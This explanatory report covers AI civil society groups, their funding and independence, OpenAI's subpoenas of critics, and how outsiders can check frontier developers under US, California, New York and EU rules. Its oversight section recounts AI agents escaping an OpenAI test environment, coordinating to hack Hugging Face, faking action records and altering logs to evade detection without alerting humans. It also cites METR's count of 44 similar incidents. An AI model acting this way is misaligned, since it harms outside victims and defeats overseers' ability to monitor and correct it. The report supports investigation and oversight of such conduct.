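
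## Who are the civil society groups, and whom do they represent?

The civil society groups that work on AI range from national unions to a watchdog with one employee. Like safety researchers, they disagree about whether to focus on present harms or the risk of extinction. Most people without access to frontier models have never joined one of these groups or had a say in who runs it. Some groups still work closely with these people, and others have asked the public what it wants.

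### What the groups do

Digital rights groups oppose intrusive uses of technology, especially by governments. India's Internet Freedom Foundation maps the country's facial recognition projects and presses officials to explain how they use AI in public places. In Brazil, the O Panoptico project had documented 535 facial recognition projects by April 2026, which may monitor more than 97 million people. The software can misidentify people who have never used AI.

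Consumer groups scrutinise how companies treat their customers and the public. Public Citizen, an American group, tracks corporate lobbying on AI, and the Consumer Federation of America estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud. Common Sense Media reviews AI products for parents and campaigns for rules to protect children.

Unions bargain over how employers use AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike, partly to get safeguards against AI-generated scripts and digital replicas of performers (Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, 2025).

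Other groups campaign against catastrophic risks. PauseAI wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes by a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Encode, an American non-profit, focuses on legislation.

Research and watchdog groups supply evidence that other civil society groups use. The AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies, and the Midas Project monitors whether leading AI developers are transparent and ethical.

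Groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America often do several of these jobs at once. CIPESA, which works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa, has assessed what AI means for democracy in 14 African countries. The Jordan Open Source Association builds its own AI tools.

### The CIVICUS study

CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* covers many groups that rarely appear in debates about frontier models. CIVICUS surveyed its member organisations and received 293 replies. It also reviewed existing research, interviewed seven experts and held a 90-minute discussion with eight representatives of organisations that use AI. Members chose whether to reply, and those with no interest in AI may have been less likely to, so the survey's percentages describe these 293 organisations and not civil society as a whole.

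The groups worried most about surveillance. In CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, 56% were concerned about surveillance of digital spaces, 50% about surveillance of public spaces and 43% about predictive policing. AI-generated content, which opponents can use to discredit the groups, concerned 46%. Russian authorities use facial recognition to stop people who joined past protests from joining new ones. Spring NGO, a disability rights organisation in Pakistan, said fear of monitoring could keep people away from its events. A group will find it harder to learn what people want if they are afraid to attend its meetings.

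Many of the groups have little access to AI. According to CIVICUS's *Civil Society Deployment of AI*, 63 of the 293 did not use AI, and over half of the other 230 used it in very limited ways, mostly for research. The most common obstacle was a lack of money and technical skill, followed by a lack of models suited to local languages and conditions. An arts foundation in Zimbabwe said it couldn't use free AI tools because they worked mainly in English, while its audiences were more comfortable in local languages. A Sri Lankan respondent used ChatGPT to improve the English in grant proposals, but found that funders tended to reject proposals that looked AI-written.

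Of all respondents, 60% worried about spreading misinformation and 56% about privacy. A Nigerian group that works with LGBTQI+ people warned that leaked personal data could put lives at risk. But only 38% of the groups that used AI clearly said they tried to deal with ethical and human rights risks. CIVICUS attributes the low share partly to limited use of AI and partly to a lack of expertise.

Thirty-seven groups, or 13%, had experience of developing their own AI. Most of the examples are small tools for one purpose:

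- Nuha, from the Jordan Open Source Association, detects hate speech against women in Arabic dialects.
- Ask Aunty, from the media outlet Raseef22, answers questions about sexual and reproductive health in Arabic. Users don't need an account, and the only personal information it stores is their country.
- Zuzi, from the South African organisation GRIT, tells survivors of gender-based violence about their rights and the legal services available to them.
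- A Nigerian group's tool looks for signs of corruption in audit reports and drafts petitions to anti-corruption agencies.

The work on Nuha shows what a local group can add. Its makers collected social media posts and removed personal information, then women who worked in human rights labelled them. Feminist organisations in Jordan helped decide which terms and kinds of violence to include. The hardest part was telling hate speech from legitimate speech, since a model that flagged everything would silence people. An outside developer could hire Arabic speakers to label posts, but might not know which threats women in Jordan receive.

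These groups also need data and computers. CIVICUS's *African Languages and Natural Language Processing (NLP)* describes how Masakhane, the African research network, has built public text and speech datasets. One covers ten languages and is used to train software to recognise names of people, places and organisations. Code for Africa lets partner organisations experiment with models on its servers, with help from its engineers. CIVICUS says much more about how groups built their tools than about how well the tools work, so the benefits to the public are still uncertain.

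Only 17% of the groups in CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* (about 50 organisations) sought to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such work. The obstacles included a lack of money and skills, visa rules, the cost of travel to international meetings, and the use of English at them. An organisation in Afghanistan said it stayed out of AI advocacy because of security concerns.

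### Money and staff

Industry has far more people working on AI policy. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 US federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025. The vast majority represented corporate interests. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so it overstates the number who specialise in it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

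The biggest companies have since increased their lobbying. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies lobby on many subjects, and some favour more oversight, so they do not spend all of this money opposing what civil society wants.

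Some of the groups on the other side are tiny. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project. A commenter on PauseAI's fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, asked whether volunteers knew that the organisation had money only until October.

Cuts in foreign aid have also hurt groups that could speak for people in poorer countries. Statewatch's *UN report warns of existential threat to civil liberties* cites a UN Women survey of groups in 44 countries. Ninety per cent reported reduced funding, and nearly half expected to close within six months.

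Groups concerned with catastrophic risk have some wealthy supporters. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. AI safety funders also pay for scientific research, so not all of this money is for advocacy.

Supporters of AI safety have also become significant donors in American elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the midterm elections by mid-October. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups. These totals are only roughly comparable, because the first counts money spent and the second counts money given, some of which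 the recipients had not yet used. They may also overlap, because some people in the industry support candidates who favour regulation.

According to an AI-generated summary of the Social Change Lab report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The summary doesn't explain the calculation, which depends heavily on what counts as "civic safety" and as "AI funding". The $120–140 million that Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give in 2026 would be more than 0.1% of a $100 billion total, but only about 0.01% of a $1 trillion total that included data centres. Spending on lobbying is also a better comparison than total investment, because most investment pays for chips and buildings, not political influence.

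### Who pays the groups?

Some AI safety funding comes from people close to the companies that civil society groups are supposed to scrutinise. Coefficient Giving, a major American funder of AI safety, has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic, according to Curi. A group that depends on such a funder might criticise Anthropic less readily than it criticises Anthropic's rivals, even if nobody asks it to. But donors who know the industry well may understand its risks sooner, and some AI researchers give money to candidates who want stricter rules than the researchers' employers do.

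Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety needs more philanthropic funders, and it offers to recommend grants to new donors and connect them with advisers. This could bring in a lot of money, but if the new donors mostly follow its recommendations, the field will have more funders without many more independent judgements about what to fund.

Corporate money can also affect which questions groups ask. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders in India and abroad readily support work on guardrails or work done alongside AI companies, but that when researchers ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all, "people cut you out". If she is right, groups can be honest in everything they publish and still leave out the option of not using AI, which matters most to someone whom a welfare system has wrongly accused.

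Free credits, like those Anthropic gives for open-source security, create a different kind of dependence. They let a small group use a model it couldn't otherwise afford, but if the group builds a service on that model, it must find the money to pay for it or rebuild the service when the credits run out. The group therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In the CIVICUS survey, 44% of respondents were concerned about depending on models that private companies in the Global North control.

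Pooled funding makes a group less dependent on any one donor. In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* described a pool of 14 foundations that supported 30 organisations and let them work independently of corporate interests. If the foundations contributed equally, losing one would cut the pool by 7%. The fund said many more organisations wanted to do this work than it could support.

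### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, and the company suggested that the groups might have links to its opponents. The non-profits called the demands overly broad and said they seemed like intimidation.

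One recipient was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. An account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* says OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

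Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, he said. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the California AI bill that Encode supported, and said it had only proposed changes to align the bill with other standards.

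This explanation is more convincing for Encode than for critics in general, because Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. Courts and the public also have a legitimate interest in knowing who funds an advocacy group. But a subpoena can burden a small organisation whatever the sender's motive. OpenAI can assign the work to its lawyers, whereas Johnston, who received a subpoena on 19 August, had no other employees to run the Midas Project while he responded. The prospect of a similar burden may deter other small groups from criticising a large developer.

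### Do they speak for people without access?

The main doubt about these groups is that nobody chose them. Rogers and colleagues' report describes the civil society response as small and mostly in the Global North. It also found that most advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer). In *AI Civil Society Database*, Bernholz and Blake of Stanford University set out to test whether a small, closely connected circle of people was behind hundreds of new organisations for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI. If so, a government that consulted ten of these groups might hear much the same opinion from all of them.

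Some advocates think a narrow membership is better. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would probably adopt simplistic demands and confuse policy debates. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the Social Change Lab report, replies that technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. Amba Kak, who focuses on AI's present harms, has come to a similar view. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says that work on government policy will fail unless groups also build grassroots power.

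Much of this disagreement depends on what a group claims to know. An expert who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon can report this without a public mandate. But expertise can't settle how much risk other people should accept, or who should get a restricted model first.

Membership bodies have a stronger claim to represent people. Union members pay dues, vote for their leaders and can reject a bad agreement. But the Writers Guild represents American screenwriters, not a Kenyan water engineer or Teresa, the patient who has never been online. International groups often rely on local partners instead. This works best when the partners help set the aims, as the Jordanian feminist groups did for Nuha. A group in London or Washington learns little from its partners if it only asks them to sign a finished statement.

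Local partners will also disagree with each other. The arts foundation in Zimbabwe wants AI that works in its audiences' languages, while Verma wants to be able to ask whether some public services should use AI at all. Both have a good claim to speak for people frontier developers have neglected, so no single group can represent everyone without access.

Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that 97% of the more than 3,100 American adults in a September 2025 Gallup poll supported regulating AI. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. Groups that call for regulation can therefore fairly claim broad support in both countries. The results show much less about which rules people want, since someone who wants to ban fake nudes and someone who wants to halt frontier development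 would both support regulation.

Neither poll shows what people want in countries where few have access. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* (2025) describes a United Nations survey that reached about 1,000 people in each country it covered, including Bangladesh and Brazil. Interviewers mostly phoned people, though the German and American surveys included online responses. A phone survey can include someone like Teresa, whom an online survey can't reach. In a country where 10% of people use AI, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about 900 who don't, enough to estimate their views to within roughly three percentage points.

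A citizens' panel gives people more time to consider each question than a phone survey, which allows only a minute or so. The organisers choose a few dozen people by lot, and the panel hears from experts who disagree, questions them and makes recommendations. This suits hard questions, such as whether a developer should withhold a model that could help both hospitals and criminals. But the organisers choose the experts, which can influence the result. To include people who have never been online, they also have to send invitations by post, provide interpreters and pay for travel.

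## Can outside groups check systems and rules they are not shown?

Outside groups can check some of what AI developers tell the public, but the companies usually hold the most important evidence. Outsiders see it only if a company, legislature, court or employee gives it to them. The US government has made checking harder by showing its framework for reviewing frontier models only to selected companies.

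A security breach in July 2026 shows how much outsiders can find out. During an internal test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. The public learned about the breach gradually, from the two companies, outside investigators and people inside OpenAI.

### What each kind of evidence can show

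Watchdogs usually start with published documents, such as a company's safety policies and incident reports, which they can compare with the law and the company's earlier statements. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Democratic congressman Casar (2026) pointed out that an attack was far larger than the company's first disclosures had suggested. Such a comparison can show that a company's account has changed, but not that the latest version is complete.

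Anyone with an account can also test a released model. Suppose a consumer group sends a chatbot 300 requests for help with fraud and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the group can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But if fraudsters send a million such requests a day, a rate just under 1% still means nearly 10,000 harmful answers a day. A single harmful answer is enough to disprove a company's statement that its model never gives them. Ordinary use could not have revealed the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were running inside OpenAI.

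Third-party access lets outsiders examine a model more deeply than ordinary users can. Testers may get an unreleased model, a version without some of its safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can find out what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards, and sometimes why it behaved as it did. But they can't learn from the model whether the company's staff ignored a warning.

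Outside groups need internal records, such as security alerts and test logs, to judge whether a company could have prevented a breach. Citing the published reports on the breach, Casar wrote that OpenAI's agents first got past its internet restrictions on 26 May, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. OpenAI let the tests continue both times. These dates support a more serious criticism than the breach alone, because they suggest the company had chances to prevent it.

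Employees can reveal problems that outsiders would not have known to ask about. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters article in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a later New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee may have seen only part of what happened, so a watchdog needs records or a second witness before treating the account as established.

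### The call for an inquiry into the breach

OpenAI first promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Several civil society groups did not think the company should be in charge of investigating itself.

Fifteen people, most of them from advocacy and research groups, wrote to President Trump on 30 July to ask for a federal investigation supported by independent auditors. They wanted investigators to establish how the breach happened, whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently but argued that the incident had shown how little the government could see of what frontier models can do.

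A day later, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), signed by more than 40 organisations, asked Congress to conduct its own investigation. The signatories included climate groups, a voice actors' association and Encode, one of the non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. The letter argued that voluntary commitments cannot compel companies to take part or guarantee an independent evaluation.

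OpenAI asked an outside group, METR, to analyse the agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment. Two were METR staff, and the third was from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

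Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. According to Casar's summary of the reports, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. Investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection, and none of the agents alerted a human.

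The investigation was still narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, while Casar says 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators could not examine the agents' first use of message boards in May or the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also lacked some of the models' output and acknowledged that they could not rule out errors in the part of the analysis they did with AI.

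On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses, according to Rep. Casar's office (2026). Casar judged OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs. OpenAI also had not said how many times its models had accessed the internet without permission, whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, or whether it had told any government agency about the breach.

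Republicans were critical too. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted many important details from its report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September.

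Congress therefore did at least part of what the 40 organisations wanted, but the request to Trump produced less. In October the administration's new AI task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, so it will be much broader than an inquiry into one breach and much less likely to establish who ignored which alert. The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

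A proposal described in Common Dreams would make such inquiries routine by creating an AI incident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The board can subpoena evidence, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records. Its investigators do not need the airline's permission to extend their work. To protect trade secrets, the proposal would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it and legally protect some confidential information.

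METR wants something similar, though not necessarily run by a government agency. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

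### Who gets deeper access, and on what terms?

In late 2026, a few technical organisations and government bodies get most of the known third-party access. Among the non-profits, METR probably has the best access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the models' chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence about how well each company could control its agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a version without the usual safeguards. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

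Other evaluators get less access. In mid-2026, Apollo Research did not have a version of Claude Fable without the filters that block some kinds of AI research. Members of Project Glasswing can use Mythos, but Anthropic gave it to them to search their own code for flaws, not to study the model itself. A rights group that wanted to know how Mythos handles questions about a protest movement would have no obvious way to get access to it.

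The terms of access affect what evaluators can tell the public. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's non-public evidence, but no company had editorial control. METR could therefore reach a conclusion that a company disliked, but the company could keep readers from seeing some of the evidence for it. Readers cannot check the withheld evidence themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on the company's.

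A developer can also decide which questions are in scope. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for dangerous uses. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) explains that OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR still made 17 recommendations, but any test that would take two months was out of scope, however important, and so was the question of whether OpenAI should release the model.

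Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it, so an evaluator that expects to ask for the next model in three months has a reason to be tactful even if nobody threatens it. METR has largely avoided depending on developers for money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need their fees, but it still needs their models. Developers also need METR to some extent, since an endorsement from an evaluator they had chosen for its leniency would convince few people, and METR could publicly refuse to evaluate a model if the access was too poor.

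Developers have good reasons to be selective. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an attacker who stole a frontier model without safeguards from an evaluator could do serious harm. Requiring evaluators to have strong security makes this less likely, but it also favours organisations with METR's budget over ones like the Midas Project, which has one employee.

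### What the law protects and what it requires

People who test models without a developer's invitation take a legal risk. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher's attempts look much like a criminal's in the company's monitoring. The company may close the researcher's account, which stops the research even if no one goes to court.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy suits people who look for software flaws, but it is less clear whether it covers people who test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or discriminates against tenants. It also doesn't stop a company from suing or banning a tester.

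The European Union has gone further through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they meet conditions such as leaving users' private data alone and not endangering the public. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

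These terms are much better than those most American testers have, but the developer publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and assesses their applications. The promises also bind only the companies that sign, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not protect outside testers, and it may not protect engineers in other parts of the company.

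SB 53 is also one of three laws that require developers to disclose information about frontier models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
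| Who receives the report | State emergency office | New office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public gets | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, anonymised yearly summaries of incidents | Safety frameworks and yearly reports from the new office | Summaries of some safety documents |

The published frameworks give watchdogs specific commitments to hold companies to. If a developer promises to stop a test when its monitoring fails, and an employee later reveals that the test continued, an outsider can show that the company broke its own rules. California can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with OpenAI's revenue but would also be quite embarrassing.

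Incident reports are less useful to outsiders because they go to officials. The Hugging Face breach may not have counted as a reportable incident in California. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that substantially increases the risk of catastrophe, and the agents' faked records might qualify. If OpenAI did file a report, the public may learn of it only as an unnamed entry in a yearly summary.

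### The unpublished review framework

Governments can also keep their own rules from the public. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that, under the order, agencies must also develop tests of models' hacking ability and set up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for the review. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the policy relies on voluntary cooperation and focuses on cybersecurity and national security.

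The administration finished the framework for these reviews by its internal deadline of 1 August. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that it then showed the document to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A few days later, news broke that the administration would not publish the framework.

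Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know them. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* (Rocco), he compares AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which officials decide on model releases and on access by foreign nationals, and whether independent experts could take part (letter published by Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework.

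On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump to ask him to release the rules. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. These groups disagree about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but they could all sign the letter because it asked only to see the rules.

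The signatories' main argument was that reviewing new models before the public sees them gives the government the power to deny or restrict public access. The export directive that suspended Fable and Mythos in June had already shown how much a government decision could affect ordinary users. If the criteria are secret, a hospital in Nairobi waiting for a model can't tell whether the delay is due to a dangerous flaw, a trade dispute or a slow official.

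The groups also argued that secrecy favours the largest developers. A company that knows what the reviewers will look for can prepare while it builds the model, whereas a small laboratory has to guess. They warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. They also said Congress needed to see the framework because it was trying to write its own rules for frontier models.

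The administration has not publicly explained the secrecy, but there is a reasonable security argument for it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that sophisticated adversaries could learn from a published framework what the government does and doesn't check. Developers might also train their models to pass the specific tests, which would make the results less informative.

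This argument strongly supports keeping the test questions secret, but only weakly supports keeping everything secret. Learner drivers know the rules of the road and who will examine them, but not the test route. The government could similarly publish which models it reviews, who conducts the reviews, how long they take and what happens if a model fails. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, so the disagreement is over how much to withhold.

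There is no sign that the White House had published any of the framework by early December. The federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

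Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing. A public framework would not solve this by itself, because it would show watchdogs how the government tests models but not how any model performed.

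### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

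The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
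| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December, meet every date in the table and still have no audit findings by the summer. The board meeting has no firm deadline either. The White House said the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carried a Reuters report.

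The Accord creates no legal duty, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

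Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, which creates a conflict of interest because an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the contract. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still get some value from those audits. But a listed American company has to publish its auditor's opinion, a public board inspects the audit firms, and an auditor that signs false accounts can face penalties. The Accord's published terms include none of these safeguards for AI audits. They also don't say what qualifications auditors need or which records companies must show them.

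The findings go to the board committee. Its members may be independent of the company's managers, but they are directors of the company. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and people who have never used AI have no seat on the committee. The announced commitments give the public no role in choosing the auditors and no right to read their reports or ask them questions.

Private audits could still protect the public. If an auditor had had access to OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June, it might have told the board committee, and the committee might have stopped the tests more than a week before the main attack. Stopping the tests would have made Hugging Face safer even if nobody outside OpenAI ever heard about the alert. But if the committee had let the tests continue, the auditor would have had nobody else to tell under the Accord, and outsiders would have known no more than they did in July.

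An auditor with a long contract and wide access to records could learn far more than three investigators can in six days. A company could let the public benefit from that knowledge by publishing the auditor's name, the limits on the audit, and a summary of the findings with sensitive details removed. The December deadlines don't require companies to publish any of these.

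## Has civil society advocacy changed laws and company conduct?

Civil society groups have helped change several laws and one company's structure, but they have been better at stopping or softening plans they opposed than at getting the binding rules they wanted. They helped defeat a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, and OpenAI dropped part of its restructuring plan after they objected. By the start of December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing.

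In most of these cases, someone more powerful wanted much the same thing as the groups. State governors opposed the freeze, and two attorneys general could have blocked OpenAI's plan. This makes it hard to tell how much the groups achieved by themselves.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Suppose 30 bills each have a 40% chance of passing without a campaign and a 60% chance with one. If groups campaign for all 30, about 18 will pass, but about 12 would have passed anyway. The campaigns therefore caused about six bills to pass, but nobody can tell which six. Groups that claim credit for all 18 overstate their influence threefold. Counting every defeat as a failure can understate their influence, because a group that fails to stop a bill may still get its worst clause removed.

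Events also change lawmakers' minds. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the American policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. By September, technology executives were asking for regulation, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If a government acts after a new model, a security breach and a petition, the timing doesn't show that the petition had any effect.

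Better evidence comes from the people who made the decision, especially if they had no reason to flatter the campaigners. The case that a group influenced a law is also stronger if the law uses the group's own wording.

### The fight over state AI laws

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. Congress has passed few rules on AI, so weakening state laws can leave people with no protection.

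In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. More than 100 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. They argued that it would remove existing protections without replacing them. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

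Some non-profits took the other side. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had promoted a pause on state AI laws since 2024, arguing that a small developer can't keep up with 50 different sets of rules. That is a serious concern, but the 2025 moratorium contained no national rules for the developer to follow instead.

The groups probably helped make the moratorium unpopular, but the governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would have objected anyway. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, made the decisive move when she abandoned a compromise she had negotiated, partly because she feared it would weaken protections for children and musicians. NOTUS attributes both the year's failures in Congress to bipartisan opposition.

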